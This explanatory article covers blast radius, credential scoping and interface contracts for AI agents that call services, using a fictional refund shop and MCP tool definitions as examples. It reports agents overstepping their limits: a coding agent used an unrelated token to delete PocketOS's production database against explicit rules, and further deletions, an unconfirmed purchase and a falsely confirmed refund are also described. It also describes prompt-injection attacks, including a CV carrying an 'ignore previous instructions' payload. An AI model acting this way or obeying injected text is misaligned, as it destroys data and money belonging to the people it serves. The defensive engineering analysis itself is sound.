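# Boundaries and interface contracts for AI agents in distributed software systems

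## AI agents as callers of services

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step and ordinary software carries them out. Businesses connect agents to the systems that hold their customer records, take payments and run their servers. An agent with those connections can refund a purchase, change a database or delete a server before anyone has read its output. Boundaries and interface contracts are two ways to limit the harm an agent can do. A boundary restricts what an agent can reach and how much it can do there. An interface contract states what an operation requires of its caller and what it guarantees in return, including its side effects.

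Boundaries and interface contracts are older than AI agents. They come from distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines work together over a network. Engineers of these systems have long had to plan for callers that crash, repeat requests or ask for things they should not have. An agent is a new kind of caller, and some of the established methods suit it better than others.

### Services, APIs and credentials

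A service is a separately deployed program that owns some data and offers operations over a network. An online shop might run separate services for orders, payments and email, or put all three into a single program, called a monolith. James Lewis and Martin Fowler's *Microservices* (2014), an essay that helped establish the term, describes an application built as a suite of small services, each running in its own process. A team can change and redeploy one microservice without redeploying the rest. Each microservice also manages its own database, so a program that needs an order's status has to request it from the Orders service instead of reading the table directly. O'Reilly's *Just Enough Microservices* adds that services are divided by business domain, such as orders and payments, rather than into parts like the user interface and the database.

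A service's API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations it offers to other programs. The API specifies each operation's name, its arguments and the form of the reply. A program that calls the service is called a client, and it usually sends its calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A call to a service takes longer than a call inside one program and can fail in more ways, since the network may lose the request or the reply.

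Before a service acts on a call, it has to establish who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorisation). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. To authorise is to make "a decision to grant access", usually by automatically checking the caller's attributes. An authenticated caller may still be refused. For example, a Payments service may authenticate the shop's reporting program but reject its request for a refund, because that program is not allowed to issue refunds.

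A program calling a service often presents a token as its credential. The token is a string of characters that an issuing system gives to the client, which attaches it to every request. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, including someone who has stolen a copy. An issuer can reduce this risk by naming the one service that should accept the token, which NIST calls audience restriction. NIST's guidelines define the "subject" being identified as a natural person, and an agent fits this scheme awkwardly. A valid token shows which account a request belongs to, but not whether the person behind the account wanted the request made.

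### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Anything further depends on a host program around it. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The code behind the tool stays out of the model's sight. The two then work in a loop:

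1. The host sends the model the user's request together with the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call carries an identifier, the tool's name and an input that follows the schema.
3. The host runs the operation, for example by calling a service's API, and collects the result or the error.
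4. The host adds the result to the model's context, the body of text from which the model works, and sends the whole back.
5. The model chooses again, and the loop repeats until it stops asking for tools.

The loop lets the host refuse a call before it takes effect, and the service behind the host can also refuse it. The host can't do this for some tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs on its own machines. A single request can set off several searches before the developer's program receives anything.

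The loop also separates what an agent writes from what it does. In the simulated refund desk of *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to grade agents, the software ignores the wording of the agent's replies. An agent that writes "your refund is on its way" without calling the refund tool therefore misleads the customer and moves no money. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests for this kind of false claim by asking the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer when no tool can issue one.

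Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection that developers had to write for every new data source. A company that wants agents to use its systems runs an MCP server, which lists the available tools and accepts calls to them. The host application creates a client for each server to exchange messages with it. The standard has spread fast. In July 2026 its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the company's own directory. MCP leaves much of the security work to others. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible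 for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's description can specify how to invoke the tool but cannot guarantee that a given call is authorised or safe.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary client

A programmer who writes an ordinary client decides in advance which calls it will make. Klochkova (2026), in *When AI Agents Call Your Microservices*, gives the example of a checkout program that calls the inventory service once per order. An agent instead chooses its sequence of calls as it runs. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes this as a chain in which the client makes a new decision with every round trip to a service, so a task of six calls can change course at six points.

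How often an agent calls a model depends on the task, but the number of calls can vary even when the task is the same. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports running a coding agent twice on identical requests with the same random seed. The number of model calls per request differed between the two runs by 12.9 on average, or 76% of the mean. Fixing the seed does not remove the variation, because a server that processes many requests together introduces tiny rounding differences. These can change a word of the model's output, and an early change can lead the agent to take different steps.

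Agents behave more consistently on shorter tasks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, most of which needed only a few calls. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, consistency was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. When the request was ambiguous, the score for arguments fell to 0.52. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and the tools were simulated. Yagubyan considers the variation in arguments harmless because it did not predict failure, and much of it was in the wording of searches or the format of dates. That conclusion is hard to extend to refunds, where one of the arguments is a sum of money.

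Text that an agent reads can also make it act against its user's instructions, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, without needing access to the recruiter's system, hides an instruction in their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

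David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which make the database always treat the input as data. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve this problem, and therefore advises assuming that attacks on the model will sometimes work and assessing the possible harm as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

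Two sets of measurements support that assumption. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate offers little protection when an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at 0.5% would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

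In the *INFUSE* benchmark (October 2026), a language model judge classed 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a set of fixed checks classed 15.4% as compromised. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. By the judge's count, the rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. An injection can spoil an agent's work even when the attacker's goal isn't met. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a rate of 8.4%, but its success at the legitimate task dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

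Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is present. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a test conversation in which a customer returns a $989.70 tablet and asks for the refund on a credit card. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile, and this customer had paid by gift card. The agent had looked up the order, including the payment method, and had every fact it needed in its context, but it still offered to send the refund to the customer's Mastercard.

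AI agents often make mistakes when calling services in tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, without testing attacks. In simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules far less often than the older ones, and severe violations were rare. The test used only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the results. Many models also remained sensitive to wording, so "end my plan" might fail even though "cancel my subscription" had worked. The paper also cites two incidents outside the laboratory. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

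Misreading and manipulation are not always easy to tell apart. In one of the refund-desk tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the agent has to write a short status update on a ticket that includes a comment from the customer, who claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. The comment is a claim that the agent ought to check, as a human clerk would, rather than a command.

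In other respects an agent behaves like any other client. Ordinary programs time out, crash and retry, and a customer who clicks a button twice can send the same order twice. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, most models performed nearly as well as before, so agents seem to cope fairly well with technical faults. Klochkova argues, from practice and without measurements, that agents may also repeat a call because the answer was ambiguous or to confirm an earlier result, even when the network and the service worked perfectly. The second request looks the same to the service whatever prompted it, so if the first one issued a refund, the second may issue another.

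Older engineering practice remains useful because of this overlap. Xiong and colleagues trace several concerns of service design from earlier systems to those built around agents, such as how to describe an interface, find a service and coordinate a series of calls. They call the analogy useful but incomplete, because the older systems had no component that could invent a fact and pass it on to the next step.

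### The refund agent

A fictional online shop provides the running example. Its refund agent handles customers' requests for their money back and has four tools:

| Tool | What it reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read message | Support inbox | Brings text written by customers into the agent's context |
| Look up order | Orders service | Reads what a customer bought, when and for how much |
| Issue refund | Payments service | Sends money to a customer |
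| Send email | Email service | Sends text outside the shop |

On a typical run, a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, finds that the shop's policy covers it, calls the refund tool for the price of the lamp and emails the customer to confirm. Other requests take more judgement. The research agent in *trajectory-judge* does almost the same job, but only two of its six scenarios should end in a refund, one in full and the other less a restocking fee. The agent should pass the other four to a person because the return window has closed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the customer has already been refunded.

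The fictional shop receives about 500 refund requests a day, or roughly one every three minutes, averaging $40 each. If the agent granted them all, it would pay out around $20,000 a day. The Payments service would allow far more, since it accepts one refund a second of up to $5,000 each. The shop's staff take 30 minutes to notice an error. Nobody at the shop chose the service's limits with an agent in mind, but those limits and the 30-minute delay determine the worst loss that a single fault could cause.

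## Blast radius: how much one failure can damage

The blast radius of an agent is the greatest harm one failure can cause before someone or something stops it. The failure might be a mistake by the model, a successful prompt injection or a bug in the host program. The refund agent's failures would mostly cost money, so the shop can state most of the agent's blast radius in dollars.

Some researchers count resources instead of harm. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes methods that represent permissions as a graph and count every resource a given party can reach. That count is easier to automate, but it gives a scratch database the same importance as the shop's order history. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and each agent a budget to spend on them, and proves that a blast radius defined this way cannot grow when one agent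 delegates to another.

Blast radius measures how much damage a failure can do, regardless of how likely it is. If the shop switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes, failures become rarer, but the worst one costs as much as before. Expected loss accounts for both damage and likelihood by multiplying each possible loss by its probability. If a fault costing $9 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day, its expected loss is $900 a day. That is small compared with the $20,000 the shop might pay out in ordinary refunds, but the fault might put the shop out of business.

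Attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. If the shop let the refund agent read product reviews as well as the support inbox, attackers would have a second place to plant instructions, but a successful attack could do no more damage than before.

An agent's blast radius depends on what it can actually do, which may differ from what its developer meant to permit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases the measure on "effective capabilities", which include credentials, open network routes and other services that will act on the agent's behalf. A warning in the prompt does not remove any of these capabilities.

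### Calculating the worst case

Five factors determine the blast radius:

1. Reach: what every credential that the agent can get hold of permits.
2. Harm per call: the most damage that one permitted call can do.
3. Rate: how many such calls the agent can make per unit of time.
4. Time: how long the calls continue before someone stops them.
5. Unrecoverable share: the part of the damage that nobody can reverse.

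Reach settles which operations belong in the calculation. For each of them, the worst loss is the product of the other four factors:

worst loss = harm per call × rate × time × unrecoverable share

If one failure can set off several harmful operations, their losses add up. The total can't exceed the amount at risk, such as the money the shop's payment account can draw on.

The fictional shop's Payments service accepts one refund a second of up to $5,000, and the staff take 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) to notice an error. If the shop gets none of the money back, the worst loss is $5,000 × 1 × 1,800, or $9 million. The shop could lower it by capping the size of a refund, the number of refunds or both:

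| Limits on the agent | Refunds in 30 minutes | Largest refund | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own limits | 1,800 | $5,000 | $9,000,000 |
| $100 per refund | 1,800 | $100 | $180,000 |
| 50 refunds per half hour | 50 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Both | 50 | $100 | $5,000 |

Together, the two caps cut the largest possible loss by a factor of 1,800 without any change to the model. They should interfere little with ordinary work, about ten requests per half hour averaging $40 each, though staff would have to handle refunds above $100. Faster detection alone would help much less. Even if staff noticed the failure within five minutes, the service's own limits would still allow a loss of $1.5 million.

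The $5,000 figure depends on how the shop counts. If the count resets on the hour and half hour, a fault that runs from 14:15 to 14:45 can use two allowances and pay out $10,000. The caps might also make a fault harder to notice, because 50 small refunds attract less attention than 1,800 large ones. A fault that went unnoticed for a day could cost $240,000 even with both caps.

Limits can also prevent an agent from completing its task. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested layers of containment, from a sandbox around the process to a cap on spending. Huang and Zhou consider the main difficulty to be finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its task.

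Rate and time matter most when harm builds up call by call. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 agent incidents, includes one in which an assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails. Its user had told it only to suggest deletions, but the instruction was lost when the assistant condensed its context. In other incidents, a single call does all the damage, so a limit on the number of calls gives no protection.

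### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers' live operations depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

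According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). To do so, it needed access to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, and it found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API.

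The agent sent one `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Railway's API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume and the backups, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor's own instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the deletion. However, the fact that the deletion happened strongly suggests that the written rules could not prevent it.

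The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which sorts AI losses for insurers, separates PocketOS's loss of data and revenue from its possible liability to customers. An estimate based only on the deleted data would leave out that liability.

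### Where the founder's and Railway's accounts differ

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited permissions, and that nobody could restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Railway's developer relations engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied that narrower tokens existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice between token types obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

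Crane was therefore wrong about limiting tokens by environment but had a point about limiting them by operation. Railway's *Public API* guide distinguishes the company's tokens by which part of a customer's systems they can reach. A staging-only token would have kept the agent out of production, but a token issued for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume, because Railway offered no token limited to domains.

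The two sides also described the backups differently. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and Railway's *Backups* page does state that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even if the customer has not set up any backups. The deletion had spread to the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable in the dashboard and PocketOS had no way to see that the data still existed.

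More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway then restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that recovery took two days. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes after they got in touch. The figures are compatible if the two days run from the deletion and the 30 minutes from that contact. In that case, most of the delay came before the technical work of restoring the data.

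Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had told another customer that a volume deletion was immediate and permanent, without mentioning disaster backups. In *Postgress volume lost*, that customer, antjanlaban (2026), described deleting the wrong volume through the same `volumeDelete` operation while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. The post does not mention an agent. The API left anyone who picked the wrong volume equally unprotected.

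PocketOS was lucky that its permanent loss was small. Before the incident, it had no promise of recovery that would have justified a lower estimate. A worst-case calculation should count data as recoverable only if someone has committed to restoring it or has shown that the restoration works.

### What Railway changed

Railway's main change reduces the unrecoverable share. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before destroying them, but its API destroyed them immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that the API would also wait 48 hours. The delay gives customers time to reverse a mistake, although it does not prevent an outage in the meantime. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups, which reduces the unrecoverable share by keeping a copy available while people work out what happened.

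The 48-hour window for cancelling a volume's deletion helps only customers who know about it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user reported that the API's success message did not mention the window. Volumes no longer attached to a service did not appear in the dashboard, so the user could not see or cancel their deletion there.

The change did not cover other ways of destroying the same data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) lost a production database in May 2026 by replacing its volume, and was told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one could not. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost bookings and financial records to a command inside the database, which left the volume intact. docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but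 was told that Railway's safeguards applied to deleting infrastructure, not to valid database commands.

Narrower credentials limit how much an agent can damage. After the incident, Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's access and recommended connecting agents through Railway's MCP server. With that setup, the user picks which workspaces and projects the agent can access, and no long-lived token has to be stored in a file. Access tokens for apps that sign users in through "Login with Railway" expire after an hour, which also limits how long a stolen token works.

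Railway's ordinary API tokens still had no read-only version in August 2026, according to the accepted answer to dimau in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The answer suggested instructing the agent to ask permission before destructive actions, the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS. The data platform Snowflake took a firmer approach in its *Sep 3, 2026* (2026) release, which lets administrators set a limit on privileges that applies only while an agent is active. The agent gets only the permissions that both the user's roles and the limit allow, so a person can keep broad access without giving all of it to the agent.

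A limit on requests would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent needed only a single request and Railway allows Pro customers up to 50 a second. The fictional shop, by contrast, gets much of its protection from a limit on the number of refunds.

A similar data loss followed the one at PocketOS. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). *Replication of Agentic Security Events* attributes 67 of its 199 incidents to coding agents. It classes 27 of the 199 as unchecked authority, where a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope for the same action. These figures don't show how often agents fail, because the catalogue doesn't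 count the tasks that went well.

### Leaks, granted permissions and shared backups

Removing an agent's write access seems like a simple way to shrink its blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends letting the agent read widely to prepare a proposal, which a separate identity with narrow write access then carries out. Agents with too little access can make mistakes because they see only part of the situation.

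Read access can also cause serious harm. Suppose the refund agent lost its refund tool but could still look up orders and send email. If the Orders service answered one lookup a second, an attacker who took control of the agent could extract 1,800 order records in half an hour. The unrecoverable share would be close to 100%, because the shop can't take the records back, and delayed deletion and backups don't undo a leak.

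*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack on Railway in which an outsider obtained a credential intended only for building customers' software. Another internal system also accepted the credential, and the attacker eventually read secrets belonging to as many as 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers learned of the intrusion six and a half hours after it began and needed almost 26 hours in all to remove the attacker.

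*Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) warned customers of the database company Prisma that anyone holding one of its connection strings can read and change the whole database. An agent that can read such a string has write access in effect, even if all its own tools are read-only, so the shop has to count what the secret permits as part of the agent's reach.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can grant permissions, because its current permissions may look harmless but one call can extend them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* measures blast radius up to the point where a new authorisation decision is required, which works only if somebody other than the agent makes that decision. If the refund agent's credential also let it edit its own limits, the $100 cap would no longer limit the damage and the worst loss would return to at least $9 million. The calculation must include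 every permission the agent could give itself, directly or through another service.

Backups reduce unrecoverable damage only if they survive the failure that destroys the original. Crane described PocketOS's volume backups as "a copy in the same blast radius as the original". Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* guide lists operations for deleting both volumes and backups, so a caller whose credential permits both can delete a volume and its backup in two calls.

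In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, and the fund's copies in another region did not prevent the loss. A backup with a different provider saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide now advises customers to export their own copies, because only offsite copies survive the deletion of a project or volume. It suggests using either a separate Railway storage bucket or a store outside Railway. The outside store is safer against a failure like the one at PocketOS, because a Railway account token can reach everything in the account, including the bucket. Railway also recommends practicing a restoration and recording how long it takes and how old the copy is. From those two numbers, the shop could estimate how long an outage might last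 and how many recent orders it would lose.

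## What an interface contract must say

Caps on the refund tool limit how much the fictional shop can lose, but an agent that stays within them can still refund the wrong order. The interface contract sets out what a correct refund call looks like. A full contract for an operation has seven layers:

1. Data types: the form of each argument and of the reply, such as a whole number or a date.
2. Preconditions: what must be true before the call, for example that the customer has paid.
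3. Postconditions: what the service guarantees after a successful call.
4. Side effects: anything else the call changes, inside the service or outside it.
5. Errors: how the call can fail, and what has already happened in each case.
6. Limits: how large and how frequent the calls may be.
7. Version: which edition of the contract applies, and for how long.

### Design by contract

Preconditions and postconditions come from design by contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s along with the programming language Eiffel. Meyer treated a call as an agreement in which the caller must meet the preconditions and, in return, the routine it calls must deliver the postconditions. He added invariants, which must hold before and after every call. In the Payments service, for instance, the refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid. The program can check all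 these conditions as it runs. A broken precondition points to a fault in the caller, and a broken postcondition points to a fault in the routine.

Contracts also help engineers join components. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) explain in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that one component's postcondition can satisfy the next one's precondition. They add that the method does not transfer directly to agents, because an agent's instructions are prose and its behaviour varies. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which adapts design by contract to business agents, similarly notes that the original method assumes identical inputs produce identical outputs.

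An agent also rereads the contract on every run, mostly as prose, and may guess at whatever the contract leaves out. A programmer asks a colleague about anything unclear, then writes code that makes the call the same way every time. Suppose the contract for a refund tool doesn't give the unit for `amount`. A programmer who guesses wrongly will probably find out in testing. An agent might send 4000 for a $40 lamp on one run and 40 on the next, which would refund only 40 cents if the service counts in cents.

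### A contract for issue_refund

The shop could write this contract for its refund tool:

| Layer | Contract for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|
| Data types | `order_id`: "A-" and four digits. `amount_cents`: a whole number from 1 to 10,000. `reason`: "damaged", "not_delivered" or "returned". |
| Preconditions | The order belongs to the customer who asked for the refund. The customer has paid, and the return window is open. |
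| Postconditions | One refund of exactly this amount goes to the original payment method. The reply gives a refund number and the amount still refundable. |
| Side effects | The order's status changes. The payment provider emails the customer a receipt. |
| Errors | `not_eligible` and `over_limit`: no money has moved, so pass the case to a person. `unknown_outcome`: money may have moved, so look up the order before doing anything else. |
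| Limits | $100 in total per order, and 50 refunds per half hour. |
| Version | 2, supported until at least 30 June 2027. |

Several of these entries close a gap that an agent might otherwise fill with a guess. The $100 limit applies to the order because an agent that met a limit on single refunds could split a $150 refund into two calls. The receipt is there because the agent has an email tool of its own and might send the customer a second message. Each error states whether money has moved, since an agent that can't tell may issue the refund again. (An idempotency key, a label by which the service recognises a repeated request, gives further protection.)

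### How an MCP tool definition expresses the contract

An agent usually meets a contract like this one as an MCP tool definition. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, lists seven fields: a name, a display title, a description, icons, an input schema, an output schema and annotations. The schemas use JSON Schema, a notation for the permitted structure of a piece of data. The core of the refund tool's definition might read:

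```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a paid order to its original payment method. Use only for the customer who wrote the current ticket. At most $100 in total per order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000 },
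      "reason": { "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "returned"] }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schemas specify the data types exactly. If a server publishes an output schema, its structured results must conform to that schema. The annotations describe the side effects roughly. Errors, limits and the version have no fields of their own, so they go in the description, along with most preconditions and postconditions.

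The Model Context Protocol (MCP) distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means the server could not process the request, for example because it has no tool of that name. A tool execution error means the operation itself failed, for example because a date was in the past. The MCP specification advises hosts to pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. That works well for a malformed order number. But after an `over_limit` error, the shop wants the agent to stop, and it can convey that only through the wording of the message.

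Much of the contract is therefore in the description, which MCP does not check. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the model relies on this free text to decide whether and when to call a tool. The model also reads any descriptions of individual arguments in the schema. Anyone who can edit this text can influence the agent without changing any code.

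Tool descriptions are often poor even when they are honest. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found repeated tool names in 73% of them. Thousands explained a parameter incorrectly or did not describe what the tool returns. The study then altered descriptions to test how the changes affected models' choice of tool. Defects in explaining what a tool does had the largest effect, at 11.6%, followed by inaccuracies at 8.8%. The experiment did not measure how often poor descriptions lead models to pass wrong arguments, which matter more for a refund.

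Longer descriptions are not always better, because they take up space in the model's context. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 developer comments about connecting MCP tools. Some reported that tools failed because their descriptions were too long. Prompts had reached about 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions. The shop should use its descriptions for what the schema can't express, such as whose order the agent may refund.

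### Why hints bind nobody

The annotations include four hints about a tool's behaviour. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's March post on annotations gives the value that a client should assume when a hint is missing:

| Hint | What it indicates | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
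| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

These worst-case defaults happen to suit `issue_refund`, so the shop could leave all four out. The default that marks a tool as destructive fits less well. A refund is arguably non-destructive because it adds a payment and deletes nothing, but the shop may never get the money back.

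In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. When these labels, called annotations, were first discussed, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. According to the MCP post, most clients in practice trust any server that has been installed.

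Even an honest server's hint only describes the tool. It enforces nothing, and a bug can make it false. The post therefore separates hints from contracts and says that a rule that must hold belongs in the authorisation layer or the runtime, which can stop a call. A host can still act on an untrusted hint that makes it more careful, since a false `destructiveHint: true` leads at most to an unnecessary confirmation. But it should not skip a confirmation because an unknown server has labelled its tool read-only.

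Hints are also fixed for each tool, so a $1 refund and a $100 refund made with the same tool get the same hints. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations (2026) lists as an open question whether to add annotations that can change between calls.

### A valid call for the wrong customer

Maria writes that her $40 lamp, order A-1042, arrived broken. The agent swaps two digits and makes this call:

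```json
{ "order_id": "A-1024", "amount_cents": 4000, "reason": "damaged" }
```

The call satisfies the schema, but order A-1024 belongs to another customer, who paid $60 for a rug last week. The order exists, it is inside the return window, and $40 is less than its price. If the Payments service checks only those three facts, it sends Maria's $40 to that customer.

Different checks catch different mistakes:

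| Mistake | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The amount is "forty dollars" | The input schema |
| The refund is $90 for a $40 lamp | The service's record of what the customer paid |
| The order belongs to another customer | A comparison with the verified author of the ticket |
| The lamp was never broken | Nothing in the call or in the shop's records |

To fix the third mistake, the service must get the customer's identity from somewhere other than the model. If the model filled in a `customer_id` argument, the agent could look up A-1024 and copy both numbers from the result, and the refund would go through because they matched. The host program has a record of which ticket the agent is working on, so it can attach the customer's number itself, and the service can refuse any order that belongs to someone else. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* likewise turns preconditions into requirements for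 evidence and authority. For invariants, it relies on an external control point instead of checks inside the program.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) places such checks in a gateway between the model's proposal and the action. In its example, an agent manages the batteries in a fleet of service vehicles. The gateway validates and simulates each proposed command before it runs, and a supervisor allows only reversible commands. If a check fails, the system takes no action and calls a person. MCP also requires servers to validate all inputs, but it cannot supply the shop's rules about who owns which order.

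Validation cannot establish whether the lamp was broken. The shop can ask for a photograph, cap the refund or accept that some false claims will get through, as it would with a human clerk.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The 2026-07-28 revision of MCP affects how developers write contracts because it removes sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, a client could open a session with a server and attach the session's identifier to every later request. The server could store information under that identifier, such as the contents of a shopping basket, where the model couldn't see it. Each request is now self-contained, and the list of tools may vary with the caller's authorisation but not with the connection.

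A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns an explicit handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns a `basket_id`, which the model passes to `add_item`. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools, but they give no measurements.

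Handles could prevent Maria's problem. When a ticket arrives, the host could open a refund case tied to her order, and `issue_refund` could take the case's handle instead of an order number, so the agent would have no digits to swap. The agent could still pass the wrong handle if its context contained handles for two cases. The specification has servers check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle, but the refund agent is allowed to use all the shop's open cases, so this check would not catch the mix-up. Giving the agent one ticket per run would remove most of the risk.

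The revision also lets tool schemas use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, which the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), had made the default version. The release candidate announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists the additions, including conditional rules. With these, the shop could require a photograph's identifier whenever the reason is "damaged". Some preconditions can therefore move from prose into a form that software can check, but only if they concern the arguments themselves and don't require looking up other information, such as who owns an order.

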